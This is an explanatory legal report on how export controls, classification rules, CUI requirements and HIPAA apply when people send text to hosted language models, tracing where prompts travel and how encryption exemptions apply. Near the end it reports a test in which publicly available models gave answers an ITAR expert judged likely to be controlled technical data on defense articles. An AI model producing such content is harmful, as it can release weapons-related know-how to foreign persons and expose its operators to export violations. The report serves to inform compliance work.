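# How general-purpose language models handle export-controlled, classified and protected health information

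## What controlled information is, and where text goes inside a language model service

Controlled information is information whose disclosure the law restricts. In the United States, it includes military and diplomatic secrets, nuclear weapon data, engineering details of weapons and sensitive civilian products, a large amount of unclassified government paperwork, and patients' medical records. Congress and presidents created the rules for these categories separately, starting in the 1940s, with paper files, laboratory visits and, later, computer networks in mind.

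A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, after training on a very large body of writing. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can summarise a contract, explain a circuit or draft a letter to a patient. People use them on work documents, some of which contain controlled information. Whether an exchange breaks a rule depends partly on what makes the information controlled and who may have it, and partly on which people and machines the text reaches after the user submits it.

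### Classified information and Restricted Data

Classified information is government information that an official has placed at one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, because its disclosure could damage national security. The main rules come from a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), rather than a statute. The order sets four conditions for classification. An "original classification authority" (the president, the vice president, an agency head or an official delegated the power) must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The subject must fall within one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence sources and infrastructure vulnerabilities. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official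 who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises the system, named the order as the source of the classification rules. Changes may come, since the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, spent much of 2025 on options for structural reform.

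A person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (the security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need to know" the information for an authorised government task. President Obama's executive order on classified information defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of it. Under that definition, a technician who could open a file has access to it, even if they never open it.

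Markings only record a classification decision, so information that an official has assigned to a level stays at that level even if other required markings are missing. A leak does not declassify it either. Anyone who extracts or paraphrases a classified passage must carry the markings forward into the new document. Officials can also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal a sensitive connection. A contractor who writes something that seems to need classification must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide, and protect it in the meantime.

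The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data by subject. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the Department of Energy presumes that new information within this definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification rules on it, which is why people call such information "born secret."

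The Director may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security, and must consider, among other things, how widely known it already is. The Department of Energy presumes that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing and with a notice to the public. It is less clear how far the presumption binds a private author before one of them signs.

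An unmarked file can also contain Restricted Data. The government's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* is meant to help people notice such cases, but does not authorize them to declassify anything. Cleared people who come across apparent Restricted Data in open literature must not confirm that it is classified or accurate, so an outsider who wants a quick expert opinion on a published text will usually not get one. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the Restricted Data rules to expire five years after July 13, 2026 unless the department extends them. That change holds only if adverse comments did not first force the department to withdraw it. The statutory definition of Restricted Data does not depend on these rules.

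### Export-controlled information

Two sets of export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, tells its staff that the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List, and that the Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications).

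The ITAR definition of "technical data", reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, has four parts. The broadest is information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article, in any form from a blueprint to a photograph. The others are classified information about defense articles and services, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defense articles. The University of Washington's *Technical Data* notes that the definition excludes basic marketing information and general system descriptions. For example, the procedure for aligning a missile's seeker is technical data, but a brochure that gives the missile's purpose is not.

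EAR "technology" is the information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. According to the University of Pittsburgh, "use" has six elements (operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing), and someone releases "use" technology only by disclosing all six. For 600 series items, which moved from the ITAR to the EAR, one element may be enough.

Neither regime requires an official to look at a document before the controls apply. The exporter, which may be a company, a university or a single engineer, works out whether the information is on a list and whether a licence is needed. An exporter in doubt can ask the government for a ruling.

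Who may receive the information depends on nationality and immigration status. US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees count as US persons, and so do companies organised under US law. Everyone else is a foreign person. Letting a foreign person see the information, or describing it to them orally, is a "release", and a release inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a "deemed export" under the EAR, and the ITAR include it in their definition of "export". The University of Pittsburgh notes that a foreign researcher can operate an EAR-controlled machine in an American laboratory without a licence but may need one to receive the technology behind it. Whether an export needs a licence under the EAR depends on the item and the country, while almost every export under the ITAR needs one.

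Both regimes exclude published information, but under different conditions. According to Berkeley Lab, putting unclassified technology on an open website makes it "published" under the EAR. The corresponding ITAR provision covers public release in any form only after the responsible government agency has approved it. A weapons drawing that someone posted to a forum without approval may therefore still be technical data, even if many people have downloaded it.

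### Unclassified government information and health records

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The term replaced various older labels, such as "for official use only". Executive Order 13556 created the programme in 2010, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) was still reporting to the president under the order in August 2025 (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). The National Archives keeps a public registry of categories, which range from tax records to export-controlled research. The employee or contractor who creates a document checks it against the registry and marks it. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance, though some documents carry further limits, such as a bar on foreign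 nationals. Holders must follow the handling rules even if a document has not been marked as it should be.

Protected health information (PHI) is a legal category under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Information is PHI if it concerns a person's health, care or payment for care, identifies that person, and is held by a health care provider, an insurer, a claims clearinghouse or one of their contractors. It needs no official designation, and there is no list of secret subjects. Staff may use PHI for treatment, payment and running the organisation. An outside contractor may handle it under a written agreement, and most other disclosures need the patient's authorisation. A record stops being PHI if a hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or has an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small.

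European law sets two of these boundaries differently. The EU's data protection regulation covers health data held by almost anyone, except for purely personal use, so a fitness app has duties there that HIPAA often would not impose. The EU's dual-use export rules apply mainly when technology leaves the Union. They have no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, under which a conversation between two colleagues in the same room can require a licence.

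### What a breach costs

Government employees and contractors who disclose classified information, even through negligence, face sanctions from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. Prosecutors can also bring charges under the Espionage Act, which carry up to ten years in prison for most offences and more for delivering secrets to a foreign government. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a penalty of up to life in prison if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to ten years if the offender had reason to believe the data would do either. This law applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not.

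Wilful export violations carry up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under both ITAR and the EAR. Civil penalties need no proof of intent. The Department of State imposes them for ITAR violations, and PolicyRisk's *State Department Raises Fines Because Inflation Hits Everything* gives the main maximum since January 2025 as $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That maximum still applies because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The EAR maximum is lower, at $364,992 per violation in 2024 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations*, and has risen a little since.

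| Regime | Who sets the status | What triggers it | Who may receive it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An authorised official | A decision that disclosure would damage national security | Cleared people with a need to know | Discipline, loss of clearance, prison |
| Restricted Data | Congress by definition; the Energy Department case by case | Nuclear weapon or nuclear material content | Cleared people with a need to know | Up to life in prison |
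| ITAR technical data | The exporter, subject to State Department rulings | Content required for a listed defense article | US persons; foreign persons under licence or exemption | Civil penalty of about $1.27 million or more; up to 20 years |
| EAR technology | The exporter, subject to Commerce Department rulings | Content necessary for a listed dual-use item | Depends on item, country, user and purpose | Civil penalty above $364,992; up to 20 years |
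| CUI | The creator, following the registry | A law or policy calling for protection | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | Discipline, loss of contracts, penalties in the underlying law |
| PHI | Nobody; the definition applies by itself | Identifiable health content in a covered holder's hands | The patient, care staff, contractors under agreement | Civil fines up to about $2 million a year per provision; up to 10 years |

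### Decision, content or holder

For language models, the basis for controlling information matters more than the size of the penalty, because it determines what a computer can check. Information is classified because an official decided that it should be. A program can search for the word "Secret" at the top of a page, but it cannot detect the decision itself, which still applies when someone copies a paragraph without the heading. Restricted Data, technical data and technology are controlled because of their content, so a sufficiently expert person or machine may be able to recognise them from the text. The status of PHI depends on who holds the information as well as what it says. "Maria Lopez's biopsy was positive" is protected in a clinic's records, but not under HIPAA when Ms Lopez types it into a chatbot herself. The status of CUI depends on both its subject category and a connection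 to the government, which the text may not mention.

Even the content-based regimes depend on facts outside the text. Two word-for-word identical descriptions of a radar component can differ in status because one appeared in a library book. A compilation can be classified even if none of its sentences is classified on its own. Anyone who has only the text, as a language model often does, therefore can't always tell whether it is controlled.

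### The path of a prompt

In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers and the user reaches it over the internet. Suppose an engineer at an American missile manufacturer copies a paragraph on realigning a guidance unit from an unmarked maintenance note, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The paragraph is ITAR technical data because a mechanic would need it to maintain a defense article. The engineer is allowed to see it, but now that it has been sent to the provider's computers, other people may be able to see it too.

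The text is first on the engineer's device, where browser extensions, writing assistants and the employer's monitoring software may capture it. An engineer who attaches the file instead of pasting a paragraph sends the whole document, often with its hidden comments and revision history.

The browser encrypts the message before sending it, so an eavesdropper on the network gets only scrambled data. That protection ends at the provider's front-end servers, which often belong to a separate cloud company. From there on, the provider's systems hold the text in readable form or hold the keys to decrypt it. Software checks the account, saves the message to the chat history and passes the request to a data centre with spare capacity, possibly in another country unless the contract fixes the region. Administrators at the provider and the cloud company may be able to read the text at this stage, depending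 on how the service restricts their privileges. That ability would count as access under the classification order's definition, even if nobody read the text.

Next, a program assembles the model's input, of which the user's message may be a small part. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, any stored notes about the user, attached files and the latest question. The program splits all of this into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. A model typically keeps no memory between requests, so the service supplies the earlier conversation again at every turn, and a paragraph pasted once can be processed again with each follow-up question. Many services also run detectors over the input and the reply. These are programs, often smaller models, that flag text of a given kind, and an outside company may operate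 them.

The model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training, which the provider loads into the memory of specialised chips. The chips combine the tokens with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, select one, add it to the input and repeat. Answering a question does not change the weights, so the engineer's paragraph does not become part of the model at this point, and a stranger who queries the same model a minute later gets nothing from it. However, the calculation leaves intermediate results in memory, and providers often keep these for a while so that follow-up requests need less computation. If the software that separates customers fails, one customer's text can appear in another's session.

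The reply is a shorter paragraph about realigning a guidance unit, reworded but with much the same technical content. Whatever its legal status, it is in practice a second copy of that content. It becomes part of the chat history, and the engineer may paste it into an email or create a shared link that anyone with the address can open.

Providers log requests and replies to find faults, bill customers and catch abuse. They keep these logs after the conversation ends, for a period that depends on the product and the contract. Some business customers negotiate for no retention. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete it from logs or backups, and litigation can override the normal deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

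Some of these records reach human reviewers. A detector may flag a conversation for a safety team, a customer may report a bad answer, or the provider may pay contractors to grade samples. This is the clearest point of exposure on the path, because a person outside the authorised group reads the text. The relevant facts about the reviewer depend on the regime. For the engineer's paragraph, it matters whether the reviewer is a US person, regardless of location. For a Secret paragraph, it would matter whether the reviewer has clearance and a need to know. For a clinic's note, it would matter whether an agreement with the clinic covers the reviewer's employer.

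The last stage, later training, is optional. Providers select and filter some past conversations and use them to adjust the weights of a new model. Many business contracts rule this out, while consumer products often permit it unless the user objects. Training usually leaves no retrievable copy of any one document, but a model can memorise a passage closely enough to reproduce it, and anyone who can query the model might then extract it. The provider has no way to remove that passage from the finished weights as simply as it could delete a log entry.

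### Retrieval and outside tools

An organisation that wants answers from its own files can avoid that problem by using retrieval, which means finding relevant passages when someone asks a question and adding them to the model's input. Software first cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts each question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. The model's weights do not change, and an administrator can withdraw a document by deleting it from the store and the index.

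Retrieval creates additional ways for restricted text to be exposed. The index is a second copy of the collection, and the passages retrieved from it pass through the same servers and logs as anything the user types. If the search program can read every file and does not check the user's permissions, it can show a restricted passage to someone who is not allowed to open the original.

Outside tools carry text beyond the provider. Many services let a model request a web search, run code, read a mailbox or call another company's software. If the model searches the web about the engineer's guidance unit, its query may contain the detail that made the paragraph technical data. The search company receives the query and may log it under its own terms. An agent, a model that works through a task by making many such calls in sequence, can send fragments of one document to several companies, and the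 user may see only the final answer.

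## When putting controlled information into a model breaks the rules

Each set of rules applies a different test to text that a user sends to a model provider. The export test is where the text goes and whether a foreign person receives it. The HIPAA test is whether the provider has signed a particular kind of contract. For CUI and classified information, the main test is whether the computer system meets the government's security requirements.

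### Exports by upload

Under the ITAR, a US person needs a licence or an exemption to disclose technical data to a foreign person, "regardless of the manner in which the technical data is transmitted", as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. This covers uploads as well as letters and phone calls. For someone using a model, the most important parts of the ITAR definition of "export" are any actual transmission out of the United States and a transfer to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. "Person" includes companies, so an American engineer who uploads a drawing to a chatbot company based abroad has exported it, even if nobody there opens the file.

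The EAR definitions are similar, and *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the August 2026 text from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies them to technology and source code. BIS amended the same part of the rules in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns foreign companies' use of advanced chips.

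Potential access by a foreign person is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a foreign person who could look at technology but has not done so has learned nothing from it, and that even a brief look at an item may not reveal how to make it. The Department of State took the same position in *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), but added that once a foreign person reads technical data, whoever provided the access is an exporter. So if a foreign administrator could open the engineer's chat history but never does, there has been no release.

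A further ITAR rule makes this less reassuring. The ITAR define "access information" as anything that lets someone read encrypted technical data in unencrypted form, such as a decryption key or a password. Anyone who gives a foreign person access information that could open technical data must first have an authorisation to release the data itself. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) states that providing the password without this authorisation is a violation. The Department rejected requests to limit the rule to people who know that a release will follow. The equivalent EAR rule does have that limit. A cloud company that gives a foreign technician the decryption keys to a storage system could therefore break the ITAR without knowing that a customer had stored a missile drawing there.

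The EAR and the ITAR also treat nationality differently. Suppose a reviewer at the provider gave up Chinese citizenship, became Canadian and now works in Seattle on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, showing the reviewer a controlled document is an export to Canada, because only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, it is an export to both Canada and China, because the rule, according to Lexaris, covers every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. China is on the ITAR list of countries to which the State Department generally refuses arms exports.

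A language model is not a person under either set of rules, so when it processes a text, that does not by itself release the text to anyone. Both sets of rules also exclude transfers from a person in the United States to a US person in the United States. Department of State officials called such a transfer "unequivocally not a controlled event", and BIS (2016) said that the route makes no difference, so a message between two American offices may pass through Canada. An American company can therefore send technical data to an American model provider without a licence, as long as the provider keeps it on computers in the United States and no foreign person receives it.

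If the data does go abroad, the company that uploaded it is usually responsible. The ITAR do not define "exporter", but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of an engineer who emails technical drawings to an overseas facility. The exporter in that case is the engineer or the employer, and uploading data to a foreign data centre closely resembles sending that email. If a hacker breaks into a database, however, BIS says that the hacker causes the release, not the company that stored the technology there, unless the company conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen.

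### The exemption for encrypted data

A company that wants to store or send controlled files abroad can avoid the licence requirement by encrypting them. The exemptions are in section 120.54 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations for ITAR and section 734.18 of title 15 for EAR. The ITAR provision, published on the government's eCFR website as *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, does not treat sending, taking or storing technical data as an export if the activity meets all of the following conditions.

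The data must be unclassified, however strong the encryption.

The company must use end-to-end encryption, which means the data stays encrypted from the sender, or the sender's "in-country security boundary", to the intended recipient or the recipient's boundary. Nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it. A security boundary can be a company's internal network, where the IT department encrypts files on the way out and decrypts them on the way in. BIS specified that a boundary must lie within a single country, so a multinational can't treat its worldwide network as one boundary.

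The encryption must also be strong enough. It qualifies if it uses hardware or software that complies with FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic products, or a successor, and if the company manages its keys according to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The ITAR also accept other methods at least as strong as AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. The EAR accept any "equally or more effective" method, and the exporter is responsible for making sure that the method qualifies.

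The remaining conditions concern countries and recipients. The company may not intentionally store ITAR data in a country on the State Department's restricted list, send it to a person there or send it from there. The EAR condition bars only intentional storage in a similar group of countries. Data that crosses one of these countries on the internet does not count as stored there, but State Department officials warned that data kept long-term, as is typical on an email server, does. The ITAR also require the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data.

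If a company meets all these conditions, foreign staff at a data centre can handle the encrypted file without this counting as an export. A missile manufacturer could, for example, keep backups of its drawings in Ireland, as long as it encrypted them first and kept the keys.

### Why a prompt falls outside the exemption

Encryption between a user and a chatbot ends at the provider's servers because the model needs readable text. Unless the provider is an authorised recipient, it is a third party with the means of decryption.

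In 2019, the State Department refused a request from several companies to allow services that decrypt data on the way to the recipient so that software such as a virus scanner or spell-checker can process it. The case is very similar to that of a language model, because a spell-checker also processes text without any person seeing it. The Department said that the data must remain encrypted at all times outside an authorised security boundary, but it allowed services to add and remove further layers of encryption as long as the original layer stays intact.

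The department refused two other requests that would have helped users of AI services. Some cloud customers wanted protection if their provider promised in a contract not to store data in restricted countries. The department answered that this would not serve national security, and that it would judge violations by third parties case by case. Another commenter proposed tokenization, which in this sense is unrelated to a language model's tokens and means replacing words or images with random stand-ins that only a separate key can reverse. The department rejected this because no NIST or comparable standard set a minimum level of security. A company that replaces part numbers with made-up codes before prompting a foreign service therefore cannot rely on the encryption exemption, though it may have removed enough information that the rest is no longer technical data.

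A mistake after the data is sent can also void the exemption. If anyone other than the sender, an authorised recipient or a US person in the United States decrypts the data, the State Department considers the original transmission an export.

Not every prompt containing technical data is illegal. The exemption matters mainly when data crosses a border or when foreign staff handle the encrypted copy. If the provider is a US person and runs the model in the United States, the ordinary rule on domestic transfers already applies, and the company must ensure that no foreign person sees the readable text.

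### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to hide text from the company that owns the machine. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running inside. If the program is the expected one, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it, then sends it. The model processes readable text inside the enclave, but the cloud company's administrators should see only encrypted data. Recent Nvidia chips for AI data centres support confidential computing.

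Neither export regulation mentions confidential computing, so its legal effect is uncertain. The best argument for it is under the EAR, which allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person. BIS also accepts transfers between parts of a cloud if the data is encrypted before it crosses a border and no outside party can read it. A company that has sole control of an enclave in Germany could argue that the enclave is the company's own security boundary there. The argument is weaker if the model provider wrote the program inside the enclave or can change it.

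The ITAR are harder to satisfy. Under Lexaris's copy of the definitions, using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release, with no exception for data that no foreign person sees. The State Department noted that a separate exemption lets most US persons open technical data abroad for their own use or over an employer's private network. It has not said whether the exemption would cover a model running in a cloud company's enclave.

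Inside the United States, an enclave does not change the legal test. It is useful mainly as evidence that the provider's foreign employees could not have read the drawing. That evidence depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has.

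### Health records

HIPAA has no encryption exemption of this kind, and it does not restrict which nationalities may see a record. A hospital may give PHI to an outside company that works on its behalf, called a business associate, if the company has signed a business associate agreement. The agreement lists the permitted uses and requires the company to protect the information, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the records if feasible. The company is also directly liable to the government for many violations.

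The agreement must be in place before the hospital sends any records. The US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing treats a company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key, so a hospital needs the agreement even if nobody at the provider can read the text. In the same year, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case over several failings, including storing the data of more than 3,000 people with a cloud company that had not signed an agreement.

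Even with an agreement in place, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to send no more PHI than the task requires. The exception to this minimum-necessary rule for disclosures to a health care provider for treatment doesn't apply, because a software company is not a health care provider. For example, a doctor who wants a clearer version of one paragraph should not upload the patient's whole chart.

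De-identified records are outside HIPAA. Under the "safe harbor" route, a hospital can de-identify a record by removing eighteen kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, all parts of dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postal code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover, and it must group all ages over 89 together. It also must not know of any way that the remaining information could identify the patient, so a note about "the mayor's hip replacement" fails even if it contains no name.

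The other route, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to assess the risk and document the methods and results. This can preserve details that researchers need, such as exact dates. It is impractical for a single prompt and better suited to approving an automated procedure that a hospital applies to thousands of notes. In either case, the hospital must remove the identifiers before the text reaches an outside model, which rules out asking a consumer chatbot to remove them, since the chatbot would receive the complete record.

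HIPAA usually does not apply when a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot, because neither the patient nor the chatbot company is a health care provider, an insurer or a contractor for one. Other laws may apply, such as the Federal Trade Commission's breach notification rule for health apps and state laws like Washington's My Health My Data Act. If a hospital offers the chatbot to its patients as part of its own service, the chatbot company is probably a business associate under HIPAA.

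OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign business associate agreements for certain business services, but not for ordinary consumer accounts. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which offers hospitals such an agreement and a promise not to train on their content. For ChatGPT Health, its consumer counterpart, OpenAI promised to keep health conversations separate and not to train its main models on them. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare the same month, and its agreements with business customers cover specified services. Google's agreement covers listed Google Cloud and Workspace services. Because these agreements apply to named services, a hospital has to check each feature separately. Web search or a connection to another company's software may not be covered.

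### CUI and classified information

Under the Defense Department's standard contract clause on cybersecurity, a contractor may store or process CUI with an outside cloud provider only if the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. A provider without FedRAMP approval can still qualify, but under the department's guidance from the end of 2023, an independent assessor must confirm that it meets every requirement. The provider must also help report and investigate security incidents, which the contractor must report within 72 hours of discovering them.

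A contractor that runs a model on its own computers has to meet the 110 requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which cover areas such as access control, audit logs and encryption. The Defense Department has been phasing in a certification scheme, CMMC, to check that contractors comply, and had scheduled wider use of outside assessments from November 2026. Other agencies set their own contract terms for CUI, so the cloud arrangements a document requires may depend on which agency it came from.

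FedRAMP Moderate does not require a provider to employ only US persons, so a service can be secure enough for CUI in general but unsuitable for CUI that is also ITAR technical data.

Classified information may go only onto a system that the responsible government agency has authorised for that level. For most defence contractors, that agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and each authorisation covers a particular system in a particular configuration. Controlled information arriving on a system not authorised to hold it is called a spill, and an employee who types a Secret sentence into such a system has caused one. The organisation must report the spill, isolate the affected machines and remove the information. Neither the employee's clearance nor commercial encryption excuses the spill.

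The need-to-know rule applies to each person even on an authorised system. If an analyst pastes a Secret report into a model on a Secret network, and the service stores the conversation where colleagues on other projects can open it, those colleagues have access under the classification order even if they never do.

### A missile drawing and a clinical note

Suppose an engineer at an American company wants a model to check an unclassified drawing of a missile fin, with dimensions and tolerances, for errors. The company produced the drawing under a Defense Department contract, so it is both ITAR technical data and CUI. The table shows what happens in three settings with this drawing, a Secret version of it, and a hospital's clinical note.

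| Where the model runs | The drawing under the ITAR | The drawing as CUI | A Secret version | A clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Export if it goes abroad or to a foreign person | Breach of contract | Spill | Violation, because there is no agreement |
| Enterprise service with US staff and US data centres | No export while both facts hold | Permitted if the service meets FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent | Spill | Permitted under a business associate agreement |
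| The organisation's own machines | No export unless a foreign employee or visitor receives it | Permitted if the system meets the NIST requirements | Spill, unless the government has authorised the system | Permitted without an agreement, if no outside company has a role |

With the consumer chatbot, the engineer may never find out whether the file was exported. An ordinary consumer account does not guarantee that the provider will process the file in the United States or show it only to US persons. If the chatbot company is American, the drawing may have stayed on a server in Virginia, or a reviewer abroad may have opened it. Either way, uploading the file breached the CUI clause, because the service lacked the required security. If the chatbot company is Chinese, the export is certain, and the ITAR require anyone who knows of a transfer to a restricted country to inform the State Department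 immediately.

The enterprise service solves the nationality problem only if its restrictions apply to everyone who can access the text. The manufacturer needs to ask about subcontractors, overnight technical support, the people who review flagged conversations, and any search tool the model can call. It also has to consider access among its own staff. If the engineer shares the conversation with a foreign-person colleague who reads the drawing, the manufacturer has made a deemed export even though the provider did everything right.

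If the manufacturer runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider receives the drawing. The risk comes from employees, contractors who maintain the system, and anyone who connects from abroad. The manufacturer should first find out who can read the logs, because a foreign system administrator with no reason to use the model may still be able to open its stored conversations.

A nurse who pastes an identifiable clinical note into a personal chatbot account has disclosed PHI without a business associate agreement, wherever the server is and whatever the nationality of the staff. The hospital must treat the disclosure as a breach and notify the patient within 60 days of discovering it, unless a documented assessment finds a low probability that the information was compromised. If the nurse uses the enterprise service instead, whether the disclosure is allowed depends on whether the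 hospital has that agreement with the vendor. If the model runs on the hospital's own machines, HIPAA's security rules and the limits on which staff may see the record still apply.

### Guidance and enforcement

There is little official guidance on these questions. The export agencies wrote their encryption exemptions in 2016 and 2019, before chatbots were in common use, and their explanations cover email, cloud storage and spell-checkers. The health department addressed AI more directly in January 2025, when it proposed new HIPAA security rules. It stated that existing protections cover electronic PHI in AI training data and in the models that a hospital or its contractors maintain, and it expected hospitals and contractors to include AI tools in their risk assessments.

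There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which the State or Commerce Department penalised a company because an employee uploaded controlled information to an AI model, and no published voluntary disclosure of such an upload. This is weak evidence that uploads are rare or that the agencies tolerate them, because companies normally report export violations in confidence, and the details become public only if the government announces a penalty, often years later. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law-firm article, lists unlicensed exports of technical data among the usual sources of legal risk for AI defence companies. It also warns that even an informal government inquiry can affect a start-up's funding and eligibility for contracts.

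## Whether text written by a model can itself be controlled

A missile drawing is already controlled when an engineer uploads it to a model. A summary of the drawing normally has the same status, because it still contains the controlled details. But a model can also write technical details that the user did not supply. Suppose a user abroad, with no documents, asks an American chatbot how to correct drift in a missile's guidance unit and receives a detailed and correct answer. The user has learned something that an engineer would need a licence to explain, even though no file has left a company's network.

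Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers a model's reply that contains controlled information. The ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content, so it does not matter whether a person or a program wrote it. Current models can write text that meets those definitions. When that text reaches a foreign person, the company running the model has therefore made an export and may have needed a licence. Each step is open to challenge, and both sets of rules exclude public information, which probably exempts a large share of replies.

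### Content, authorship and release

The claim that control doesn't depend on authorship is the easiest to defend, because neither the ITAR definition of technical data nor the EAR definition of technology mentions an author. Engineers' simulation programs have produced such information for decades without a person writing the figures. According to JD Supra, a dataset may be technical data if it contains simulation outputs based on controlled mission scenarios. It would be odd to control a table of wing loads from a simulation but not the same table from a chatbot.

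Other countries use similar definitions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states, shapes many national control lists. It defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI found that states interpret the definitions differently, but it was writing about models and training data, not models' replies.

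Whether a reply is a release is more open to dispute. Under the ITAR text in CustomsMobile's *Release*, "oral or written exchanges with foreign persons" release technical data. A provider could object that an exchange needs a person on each side. The objection makes little difference if the user is abroad, because sending the information out of the United States is itself an export. It matters more if a foreign student uses the chatbot in Boston, because an export there requires a release or some other transfer to a foreign person. Even then the objection is probably weak, since a company could hardly avoid the rules by using a recorded telephone message to give out missile tolerances.

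The European Union has no general deemed export rule, so a European provider might need a licence to send a reply to a user in Brazil but would not normally need one to give the same reply to a Brazilian in Paris.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

The main evidence that models can produce controlled information comes from the Law Reform Institute, an American organisation. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who used to carry out "commodity jurisdiction" analyses for the State Department, which determine whether an item falls under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles on the Munitions List, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The expert judged that every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

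Just Security acknowledges that the test was a proof of concept and does not measure how often models do this. Nobody built anything to check whether the instructions worked. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how sensitive the replies were.

The published account gives neither the number of questions nor the share of replies that the expert considered controlled. It also does not explain how the expert established that the information was not already public. This omission is more serious, because public-domain information is not technical data. "Likely" is the opinion of one well-qualified specialist, and only the State Department can make a formal ruling.

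A reply's accuracy may affect its legal status as well as its usefulness. A made-up tolerance is not "required" to manufacture anything, so a reply that is wrong throughout may contain no technical data. If a reply has nine correct steps and one mistake, the nine steps could be controlled on their own. The institute's result still makes it hard to maintain that models produce only harmless generalities. It came from simple questions to models available in 2025, and a determined user could probably have obtained more.

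### Public domain and published information

The EAR exclusion for published information is broader than the ITAR exclusion for the public domain. According to eCFR's *Published*, the EAR exclusion covers unclassified technology made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including on an open website. The ITAR exclusion, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, requires that information be published and generally accessible through particular channels, including bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Basic and applied research at American universities also qualifies if the researchers ordinarily publish it.

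The ITAR's list of ways information can enter the public domain does not mention the internet. Export Law Blog, written by a lawyer, reported that the State Department had therefore refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, by contrast, counts material on any website without access controls as public domain. Models get much of their information from the open web, so this disagreement affects many of their replies.

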